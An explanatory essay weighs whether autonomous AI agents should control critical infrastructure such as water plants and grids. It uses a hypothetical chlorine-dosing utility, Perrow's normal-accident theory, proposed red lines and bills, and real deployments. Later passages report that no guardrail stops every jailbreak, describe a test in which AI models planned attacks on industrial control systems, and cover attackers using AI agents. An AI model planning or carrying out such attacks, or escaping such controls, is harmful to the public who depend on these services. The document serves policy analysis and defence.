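# Autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure: whether to deploy them, and under what permissions, oversight, disclosure and accepted risk

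## What an AI agent can do inside critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, without a person approving each step. Infrastructure operators have relied on automatic control for decades, and many now also use statistical models to forecast demand or detect failing equipment. Agents are newer, and operators, regulators and engineers disagree about how much to let them do. Much of the disagreement depends on what an agent connects to.

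Legal definitions of critical infrastructure are broad. The usual US definition, from a 2001 statute passed shortly after the September 11 attacks, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Federal agencies sort these into 16 sectors. The European Union's 2022 directive has 11, ranging from energy and drinking water to banking and space (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026). Deciding which assets qualify has proved difficult. The US government's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Policy has since shifted somewhat from protecting individual assets towards keeping functions going, so that a town still has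 drinkable water even if a pump or computer fails.

### Control loops, setpoints and interlocks

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Its basic unit is the control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop in three parts. A sensor measures a physical quantity. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker, then makes the correction.

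A hypothetical water utility supplies a town from one treatment plant on a river. The plant adds chlorine before pumping the water to storage tanks and on to homes. A sensor measures chlorine in the water leaving the plant, and a controller slightly opens or closes a dosing valve to keep the reading at a target, or setpoint, of 1.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Control loops can be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for the next. Anyone who can change a setpoint can therefore change how the plant runs without operating a valve directly.

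Too little chlorine leaves people exposed to the microbes it controls. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Disinfectant Residual Monitoring*, some people who use water with far too much chlorine could suffer irritated eyes and nose, stomach discomfort and anemia. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources sets a maximum chlorine level of 4.0 mg/L, with minimums of 0.5 mg/L where water enters the pipe network and 0.2 mg/L within it. The invented utility uses the same limits.

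Some plants also have a safety interlock, a separate, simple mechanism that forces equipment into a safe state whatever the main controller commands. At the utility, a second chlorine sensor with its own wiring cuts power to the dosing pump if the reading passes 3.5 mg/L. NIST calls the fully engineered version a safety instrumented system. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls could not disable the protection. Some modern designs let the two communicate, and some vendors combine them in a single device, so the separation should not be assumed without checking.

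A mistake in OT tends to do more harm than a similar mistake in an office because OT commands move physical things, and a bad one can injure people or wreck machinery. Reversing the command does not undo its effect. Operators cannot recover water that left the plant an hour ago the way an administrator can restore a database from yesterday's copy. Restarting the system, the standard office remedy, is often unacceptable because the process runs continuously, and operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Failures can also spread to other infrastructure. NIST gives the example of a broken microwave link in a power company's control network, which could take a large generating unit offline and cause blackouts that affect water treatment and pipelines.

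OT equipment also stays in service longer than IT equipment. NIST puts the typical lifetime of IT components at three to five years and of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes longer; Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk* gives a range of 10 to 30. Many older systems lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and may not have the computing power to support them. An agent in such a plant would work with decades-old components, some of which may keep no useful record of the commands they receive.

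### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly map an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from the physical process (level 0) to the corporate network (level 5). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists the kinds of AI that operators use, or might use, at each level. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with partner agencies in the US and six other countries. The last column of the table below adds the invented utility.

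| Level | Equipment | AI uses CISA lists | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Chlorine sensor, dosing valve, pumps |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a safe state | The controller that holds chlorine at 1.2 mg/L |
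| 2: local supervisory | Operator screens and the control software behind them, such as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The screen where an operator types in the setpoint |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Site management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Records of flow and dose; the daily pumping plan |
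| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | AI agents and large language models for business processes; combined analysis of OT and IT data | Purchasing, billing, maintenance orders |

Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most current agents. CISA's table lists them, along with agents, only at the top, where they often work on data the plant has exported. The table lists predictive models lower down.

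That is typical practice, but there are exceptions. At the drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, a Canadian town, an agent already changes setpoints for coagulant, a chemical that clumps fine particles together so that filters can catch them. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the vendor's own account, reports a 13% cut in chemical use and says the agent works within limits that the operators manage. Coagulant setpoints belong to the supervisory levels, where CISA lists no agents. The table can also mislead because an agent that runs on an office server at level 4 can still have permission to write values at level 2. The level an agent's commands reach matters more for safety than the level it runs on.

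### Four things that go by the name of AI

"AI in infrastructure" can mean fixed automation, a predictive model, an advisory system or an agent. The hypothetical utility could have all four at once.

Fixed automation follows rules an engineer wrote, such as "if the tank falls below three metres, start pump two." An engineer can read the rule and know what the pump will do. CISA counts even fixed automation as AI in the widest sense and notes that such techniques have been in use in infrastructure for many years.

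A predictive model learns patterns from data and outputs an estimate, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a bearing will fail this month. The estimate changes nothing until a person or another program uses it.

An advisory system also recommends an action, such as lowering the chlorine setpoint to 1.0 mg/L tonight. A person decides whether to make the change and enters the new setpoint, whereas an agent would enter it itself. A guest column in Water Online (2026), a trade publication, illustrates the difference with the air blowers in a treatment plant. Conventionally, an alarm sounds when dissolved oxygen drops, and an operator acknowledges it and adjusts the blower by hand. The agent in the column continuously monitors inflow, ammonia and energy prices and does not wait for an alarm. The column promotes the idea and reports no measured results, but it draws the right contrast.

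An AI system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of certain infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples tied to draft guidelines, shows that this can be hard to determine. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. But a system that only predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water is also high-risk. The electricity examples are even harder to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but software that warns the grid control centre of an impending outage is not, because the Commission regards it as one precaution among several. The test appears to be how much safety depends on the system's output, rather than whether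 the system acts or advises.

Some real projects are also hard to categorize. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (August 2026) announced a trial of machine learning that controls disinfectant dosing in real time, with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts among the investigators. Whether that software is an agent or a sophisticated controller depends on how much it can decide without human input.

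### What an agent consists of

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies in four allied countries, breaks an agent built on a language model into parts. At the utility they would look like this:

- The model interprets the situation and selects the next action. Its goal might read: keep the tanks above three metres at the lowest electricity cost.
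- Tools are the programs the model can call, such as one that fetches sensor readings and one that starts a pump.
- Memory holds what the agent needs from earlier steps, for instance that pump two vibrated badly on Tuesday.
- Permissions are technically enforced rights to read certain data or carry out certain actions.

An agent also draws on outside data sources, such as a weather forecast, and uses a planning routine to break its goal into steps. Some agents can create other agents to handle part of a task. A chatbot may use the same model, but it produces text for a person to use, whereas an agent's output goes straight to a tool. How much harm an agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that can only read plant data can help with reporting, but with the same model and goal it could operate the plant if it were also allowed to write setpoints.

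Not every agent uses a language model. RL Core's product relies on reinforcement learning, in which software uses a score to learn which actions work well. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a warm-up phase in which the software takes in a plant's historical data, including its operators' choices. The article names chemical dosing, pumping and aeration as the best targets because they cost the most. An agent that only adjusts dosing setpoints can make only a narrow range of mistakes. One built on a language model might read maintenance logs, email a supplier and change a pump schedule in the same hour, which makes it more useful but also harder to test. CISA points out that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response, which some OT systems require.

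### A person in the loop, on the loop or absent

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen treat this difference between requiring approval and allowing an override as crucial. They also describe full automation, with no person routinely involved, and human-in-command, a strategic role in which people set goals, limits and escalation rules.

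They also suggest where each belongs. Full automation suits jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. A person on the loop suits steady operation and predictive maintenance, and a person in the loop suits decisions where an error could cause major harm, such as reconfiguring a network to restore service. Crises call for people in command. The paper gives reasons for these proposals but does not test them in operation. They correct the common assumption that a person should approve every action. Nobody approves each movement of the chlorine valve today, nor should they. An agent differs from existing automation because it can act without either a person's approval or a rule that someone wrote and checked beforehand.

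### The chlorine decision

At the hypothetical utility, the agent now reads every sensor and schedules the pumps, keeping tank levels within limits set by the operators. It is not permitted to change the chlorine setpoint. The manager is considering whether to allow this, because river water quality changes quickly after storms and only one person works the night shift.

Chlorine dosing is hard to control because its effects are delayed, demand changes and the dynamics are nonlinear, according to Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), a company research post. A simplified calculation shows the effect of the delay alone. Suppose water takes 30 hours to reach the farthest street and loses three quarters of its chlorine on the way. At a setpoint of 1.2 mg/L, that street receives 0.3 mg/L, above the 0.2 minimum. If the agent lowers the setpoint to 0.7 to save chemicals, the water leaving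 the plant still meets the 0.5 minimum there, but the farthest street will get only 0.175 mg/L. The first low reading on that street comes 30 hours after the change. By then the pipes are full of under-treated water, and a correction at the plant takes another 30 hours to arrive.

The interlock would not help, because it trips only when there is too much chlorine. There is also no obvious safe state to force, because cutting the dose makes the problem worse and stopping the supply eventually leaves the town without water. The agent's existing permission also carries some risk, since shifting pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap may keep water in the tanks longer, where it loses more chlorine.

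The manager could have the agent recommend a dose, let it change the dose after an operator approves, let it adjust the dose within a fixed range while an operator watches, or let it run unwatched overnight. The water industry has not agreed on which of these to allow. Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* announces a guide, due in January 2027, on where agents have worked in the sector and where utilities should avoid them.

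People take broadly three positions on such decisions. The first is that operators should keep agents out of control roles and let only people and fixed automation command physical equipment. The second is that cost, staffing and competition make adoption inevitable, so the useful work is preparing for it. The third is that operators should adopt agents in stages, expanding what an agent may do only under enforced limits and as evidence of its reliability grows, with an identified person or body accepting the remaining risk.

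## The case for keeping autonomous agents out of control roles

The case for exclusion can hold even if agents are good at the job. Someone can accept that an agent would set a water utility's chlorine dose better than a person on most nights, and still think the utility should not let it do so.

The argument for keeping agents out of control roles starts with the people a failure would harm. People who drink tap water did not decide how the plant runs, and most of them cannot switch to another supplier. Some of the harm is also permanent, as when people have already drunk unsafe water. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs through which an AI failure can spread far beyond where it began.

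Adopting AI agents can be hard to undo. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They conclude that infrastructure needs resilience measures now, not that AI should stay out. But a supporter of exclusion can use the same premise, since refusing an agent is easiest before staff have been reorganised around it.

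The last step in the argument is that people and conventional automation already run water plants and power grids. Deploying an agent is therefore justified only if what it adds to the present service is worth the new risk.

### Perrow's argument

The main theoretical support for this position comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that failures in different parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly affects the others, and that the process has little slack and cannot be delayed. When a system has both properties, small failures will sometimes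 combine, get past the safeguards and cascade. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are very rare.

*Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), a detailed summary of Perrow's book, describes the accident at Three Mile Island. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Backup pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. A relief valve then opened and stuck. Its indicator light showed it as closed, because the light registered only the command to close. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators then followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's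 later encyclopedia entry on the theory, operators would easily have handled any one of the four failures alone.

Perrow also distrusted the usual remedy of adding more safeguards, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet. The sheet tore loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. The same objection applies to proposals to have a second AI system monitor the first.

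Perrow plotted dangerous technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by the cost of doing without them, and concluded that society should give up only some of them. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which he thought had affordable alternatives. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerated and improved chemical plants, mining and air traffic control.

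Perrow's cost-of-alternatives criterion counts against a control agent, because the alternative is already installed and working. Nobody can give up the water supply, but a utility can run it without an agent. The agent's catastrophic potential, Perrow's other axis, depends on the plant. He had in mind systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. An agent that schedules pumps for a small town probably does not qualify, but one that could open circuit breakers across a regional grid might.

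### Whether an agent adds complexity or tightens coupling

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI, arguing that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, so normal accidents become more frequent. This is plausible in general, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that applying the theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the actual interactions in that deployment.

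Perrow's encyclopedia entry has a checklist for identifying complex and tightly coupled systems. Complex systems have shared connections between parts, many feedback loops, controls that affect one another, indirect information and processes that people only partly understand. Tightly coupled systems cannot tolerate delay and have little slack and only one way to reach the goal.

Suppose the hypothetical water utility now lets the agent set the chlorine dose as well as schedule the pumps. The farthest street still needs at least 0.20 mg/L. Chlorine falls by three quarters on the 30-hour journey there. If it keeps decaying at the same proportional rate, the fraction left after *t* hours is 0.25 to the power *t*/30.

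| Change | Setpoint (mg/L) | Travel time (hours) | Chlorine at the farthest street (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Lower dose to save chemicals | 1.0 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Pump at cheaper hours, so water waits in the tanks | 1.2 | 36 | 0.23 |
| Both | 1.0 | 36 | 0.19 |

Each change is safe alone, but together they break the limit even though no sensor, valve or pump has failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the engineering discipline of systems safety to AI, makes the general point that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

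A person could make this mistake too, especially if one operator sets the dose and another plans the pumping. An agent that handles both might avoid it, provided its model included the effect of storage time. But the agent adds a shared connection, so one faulty flow reading could now cause errors in both the dose and the pumping plan instead of only one of them. This makes the system more complex, and Piccard's summary suggests that even a small increase may matter a lot, because the systems most prone to these accidents have perhaps 90% simple interactions instead of 99%.

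Whether an agent tightens coupling is less clear-cut. The water in storage tanks gives operators time to respond when a pump breaks, and an agent told to minimise electricity costs may reduce that time by running the tanks closer to their lower limit. An agent that makes many changes an hour also gives people less time to notice a bad one. But the same software would loosen the coupling if told to keep a full day's water in reserve. The effect depends largely on the agent's goal and how fast it may act, both of which the operator chooses.

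Perrow also argued that tight coupling requires central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, while complexity requires local control, because only the people near a small failure can work out what is happening. An agent that can read every sensor and act anywhere could resolve this conflict only if it also understood interactions nobody anticipated. Sharma and Pursiainen identify this as a weakness of current AI, which struggles with situations unlike its training data.

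### Who wants agents kept out

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known paper on this side, though it is not limited to infrastructure. It sorts AI systems into five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the output picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. The paper counts only this last level as fully autonomous, so in that respect it is much narrower than its title suggests.

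"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", a paper by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, collects claims about agents from research, product marketing and news, and examines how 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, fare as autonomy rises. It finds that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Its safety argument is close to Perrow's, in that actions that look safe one at a time can combine to cause harm. It adds that human-made guardrails have a fixed scope, while an agent that writes code can keep creating processes outside it. It also cites a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking different warning systems against each other.

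Mitchell and colleagues offer a structured argument rather than measurements, and it does not settle the infrastructure question. They favour "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. An agent that can only choose chlorine setpoints from a permitted range writes no code, so their objection does not cover it, and keeping it out of the plant would require a different argument.

In December 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss red lines, meaning things that AI should never be permitted to do. One proposal in its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), would deny advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure, or executive control over it, so that "AI can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention." Participants argued mainly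 that relying on an outside company's model to run a power grid or water system is a structural weakness, and that no guardrail can stop every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). A milder proposal would "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in energy, water and finance. Both proposals drew notable support, but the report says that its red lines do not represent full consensus.

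The wider campaign uses looser wording. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" as a possible red line. That wording would allow an agent with a person watching it, which the London test would not.

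California State Senator Jerry McNerney has tried twice to require human approval by law. His 2025 bill covered state agencies that use AI to operate critical infrastructure. A person would have had to approve any action the system proposed before it was carried out, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, but CalMatters' *SB 833* lists it as held in committee in August 2026.

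The second bill, SB 1011, dealt with electricity and gas companies. Its union sponsors included three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America (Senate floor analysis, *SB 1011*). As introduced, the bill limited the use of automated decision systems in certain utility operations (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011*, 2026). By late April, it instead directed the state regulator to set standards and allowed it to prohibit individual models (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 1011*, 2026). McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on May 28 (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

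The unions have jobs to protect, and the amended bill said that AI must not displace employees needed for safe and reliable service, but their argument could still be right. Another analysis of *SB 1011* describes a requirement that utilities keep enough reviewers and design the work so that reviewers can realistically reject the AI's output. Without such a requirement, human approval could become a formality.

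Two bills in the US Congress take other approaches and would not keep agents out of control roles. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reported on a September bill that would spend $100 million on a pilot giving infrastructure operators free access to frontier models for cyber defence.

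### What exactly a ban would cover

People often talk about "keeping AI out of infrastructure" without saying which AI. The scope makes a large difference at the water utility.

| Scope of the ban | What the utility would give up | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | Demand forecasts, learned fault detection, dosing advice, the pumping agent | Operators and fixed automation |
| Agents that act without approval | The pumping agent, in its present form | Forecasts, fault detection, and advice that an operator carries out |
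| Agents in safety functions | Any agent control of the interlock or the chlorine dose | The pumping agent, forecasts and advice |

None of the campaigns and bills above would ban all AI, and the case for doing so is weak because an AI that only makes forecasts does not operate any equipment. The London red line belongs in the middle row. The narrowest ban has some support in engineering practice. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. This keeps the agent out of the final safeguards but lets it do other work. European law does not impose even this ban. The AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems, including a design that lets people oversee them, but does not prohibit fully automated operation.

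### What critics reply

Human operators using conventional automation also fail. At Three Mile Island, which had no AI, trained operators followed their training and were misled by an indicator light. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human decisions in a crisis, and the water utility has one person on the night shift. A fair test would compare an agent with that person at four in the morning during a storm. Defenders of exclusion can answer that engineers have decades of records showing how conventional equipment fails and no such record for agents, and that operators who hand over the work may lose the skill to take it back. Both are good reasons for caution now, but the first gets weaker with each year of operating data.

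Perrow's theory also covers fewer accidents than the title of his book suggests. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates that the US nuclear industry produced about 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents, and that 5 to 10% of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1% of the reports. Perrow himself attributed Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. For ordinary failures of that kind, the question is whether an agent causes fewer of them than whatever it replaces.

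Other researchers doubt that accidents are inevitable even in complex, tightly coupled systems. According to Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded to Perrow by studying how organisations that run hazardous technology avoid disaster. They developed high reliability theory, which emphasises training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Perrow, defending his own theory, counters in an encyclopedia entry that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found high reliability theory inadequate. A utility with one operator on at night does not look much like a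 high-reliability organisation, and adding an agent will not change that.

Refusing agents also has drawbacks. The London participants acknowledged that slow adoption could do major economic and social harm, and that governments might resist strict red lines for that reason. How much this matters depends on the benefit. A town could forgo the chemical savings that RL Core reports at Drayton Valley without anyone getting hurt. It is harder to turn down an agent that adjusts treatment during a storm faster than one tired operator can, if it can do so safely. A ban on every AI system that acts would also cover robots that inspect pipes and other dangerous places so that workers don't have to, even though those robots control nothing in the plant.

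The strongest objection to a broad ban is that somebody has to decide which systems it covers. The OECD post says that a red line must be precise enough to test, and suggests starting from clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases and narrowing the grey area between them. A controller that holds chlorine at its setpoint is clearly acceptable, while a language model with access to every control in the plant is clearly unacceptable. RL Core's agent, which changes a setpoint by itself but only within limits, falls in the grey area.

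A rule covering any system that "acts without approval" also covers the ordinary chlorine controller, so legislators need an exemption. McNerney's 2025 bill shows how an exemption can defeat the rule. It would have let an agency's own oversight staff review a system's actions periodically if they found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to its operation. Approval disrupts fast systems the most, so the agents that people are least able to keep up with would have had the strongest case for exemption.

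Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at systems that write and run new code. That line is easier to test, but it permits an agent that can set a dangerous dose without writing new code. A line at machine learning would exclude a small, fixed model that only estimates a sensor reading, while still permitting a badly written rule that does the same damage as a bad agent.

A more useful test may be whether engineers can list everything the system can do and check the worst combinations beforehand. The chlorine controller passes, and a dosing agent confined to a narrow range could too, but a language model with dozens of tools would not. This test fits Perrow's worry better than asking whether a system is AI. Adopting it would mean giving up a blanket ban, because some agents would be allowed into control roles.

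Even the narrow ban on safety functions is hard to apply. The utility's original rules amount to such a ban, since they let the agent schedule the pumps but not change the chlorine setpoint. If a new schedule increases the time water takes to reach the farthest street from 30 hours to 40, chlorine there falls to 0.19 mg/L even though the setpoint is still 1.2 mg/L. To keep the agent from affecting disinfection, the manager would also have to limit how long it may leave water in the tanks.

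## The argument that adoption cannot be avoided

Some people doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous agents in critical infrastructure. They expect operators to keep giving agents more control whatever critics say, and would rather prepare for this than debate it. People can make this prediction without wanting it to come true.

The prediction that adoption cannot be avoided rests on four claims: operators already use agents, competition and staff shortages leave them little choice, modern networks have too many variables for people to run by hand, and attackers now move so fast that only automated defences can keep up. Each claim is partly true, but they support different kinds of automation, much of which does not give an agent control of physical equipment.

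### Where agents already run

Google's data centres are probably the best-known example. In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind announced that a learned model had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The model only made recommendations then, and staff found that carrying them out took too much effort. In 2018 they announced a version that acts by itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions, and picks those that use the least energy within safety constraints. The local control system checks each instruction before carrying it out, and staff can take back control at any time. Google reported average savings of about 30%.

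In another case, a reinforcement-learning controller made by the Japanese company Yokogawa ran one distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. People sometimes describe this as an AI running a chemical plant, but the controller adjusted only that column's valves. Operators had adjusted them by hand because conventional controllers could not. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

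Grid operators seem to have gone less far. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, software that reads and analyses reports of generator and equipment outages but leaves the decisions to people. The US Energy Department uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Federal auditors also found AI tools "increasingly embedded" in the protected networks of power companies. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultant's account of the auditors' October report, adds that companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The audits covered several companies and are not public, so we can't tell from them how many of the tools can act.

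In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that looks for faults in the mobile network and can start to correct them. Waymo's driverless cars operate in 15 US cities.

| System | Date | What the AI does | Does it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | 2016 | Recommends cooling settings | No, advice only |
| Google data centres | 2018 | Changes cooling settings | Yes, within checked limits |
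| Yokogawa controller, Japan | 2022 trial, adopted 2023 | Adjusts valves on one distillation column | Yes |
| Drayton Valley water plant, Canada | In operation | Changes coagulant setpoints | Yes, within operators' limits |
| Los Angeles County wastewater | Trial announced 2026 | Controls disinfectant dosing | Yes, in the trial |
| California grid operator | Pilot announced 2025 | Analyses outage reports | No, advice only |
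| US Energy Department | 2026 | Finds weaknesses, models dependencies | No, advice only |
| Deutsche Telekom | Announced 2025 | Detects and corrects mobile network faults | Yes, for some corrections |
| Waymo | 2026 | Drives cars | Yes, under a state permit in California |

Operators do already use agents, as the argument claims. But most of the systems that take actions are specialised controllers with one job, and most of the results come from the companies that built or run them. At Google and in Drayton Valley, the operators also set limits that the AI cannot cross. These systems are a weak precedent for giving a language model access to a whole plant.

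More AI may be coming to critical infrastructure. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and gives no figures for adoption. Regulators may not have figures either. New York has ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to report all their uses of AI by 16 November, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*.

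### Staff shortages and pressure from above

Lee also writes that pressure from boards, executives and investors to adopt agents leaves companies less time for testing and leads them to look less closely at new vendors. This pressure is evidence that adoption is likely, but poor evidence that it is necessary, because boards can also decide not to use agents.

Staff shortages are harder to dismiss. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, written by the software supplier Xylem Vue, cites an American Water Works Association estimate that more than 30% of US water professionals will retire by 2030. Whether this leads to a shortage depends on how many of them utilities replace, which the estimate does not cover.

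The hypothetical water utility needs one operator on duty around the clock, which is 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. It employs five. In the worst case, two retire and the utility cannot replace them. The other three can cover 120 hours, which leaves 48 hours a week with nobody on duty, or six of the seven eight-hour night shifts.

The shortage shows that something must change, but an agent that sets the chlorine dose is only one way to deal with those nights. The utility could also fix the setpoint from evening to morning and have an alarm wake an operator at home, share a night operator with the next town, or raise the pay. An agent that writes compliance reports would free some daytime hours without controlling any valves. Some of these options may be too expensive, or unsafe during a storm, and the manager would have to work out which.

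It also makes it harder to notice when the agent gets the dose wrong, because the experienced operators best able to do so are about to retire.

### Networks too complicated to run by hand

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, makes an engineer's case for using agents in complex networks. Cruzes works for the network equipment company Ciena but wrote the paper independently. It covers the large data centres that train and run AI models, and the optical networks and power supplies they depend on. These systems affect one another in ways that separate teams may miss. For example, air cooling becomes impractical once a rack of equipment draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. The operator then switches to liquid cooling, which may change how much water the site needs, so a decision about computers can depend on a water permit.

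Cruzes proposes a closed loop in which sensors report the state of the whole system and agents decide what to change. A digital twin, a simulation of the real system, tests each change before other software carries it out within set limits. The paper is a survey with a proposed design, and it supports the loop more with engineering reasoning than with results from working networks.

The rapid swings in power demand that Cruzes describes are a better reason to let software act without approval than the water permit example, because nobody could respond to the swings by hand. The permit example shows how tightly the parts depend on one another, but engineers settle questions like that over months, while they design a site, so it is no reason to skip approval.

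But hardly anyone runs such systems by hand now. US grid operators already use optimisation software to set how much each power plant should generate, typically every five minutes. The software handles thousands of variables, and engineers can read its equations and constraints. The number of variables is therefore a good argument for automation, and operators accepted it long ago. To justify an agent, its supporters need to show that existing automation also falls short. Yokogawa's distillation column is useful evidence because conventional controllers had failed there, but it is hard to conclude much about a regional grid from a single column.

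Complexity can also be an argument against agents. If a network is too complicated for people to understand, it is hard for them to judge whether an agent is running it well. The digital twin helps only if its builders included the interaction that matters, which at the water utility would be the decay of chlorine in the storage tanks.

### Keeping up with attackers

The claim about attackers has become much stronger in 2026. In August, hackers attacked several US water systems, affecting water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports a warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device central to these attacks. The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant at around the same time,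 prompting a four-day shutdown, though the country's wider power supply was unaffected.

CyberScoop reported on 24 November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

AI models also appear able to plan attacks on industrial equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The models did not carry out their plans, so the test measures only part of what an attacker needs. Even so,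 it would be unwise to assume that old equipment will protect a plant because few people know how it works.

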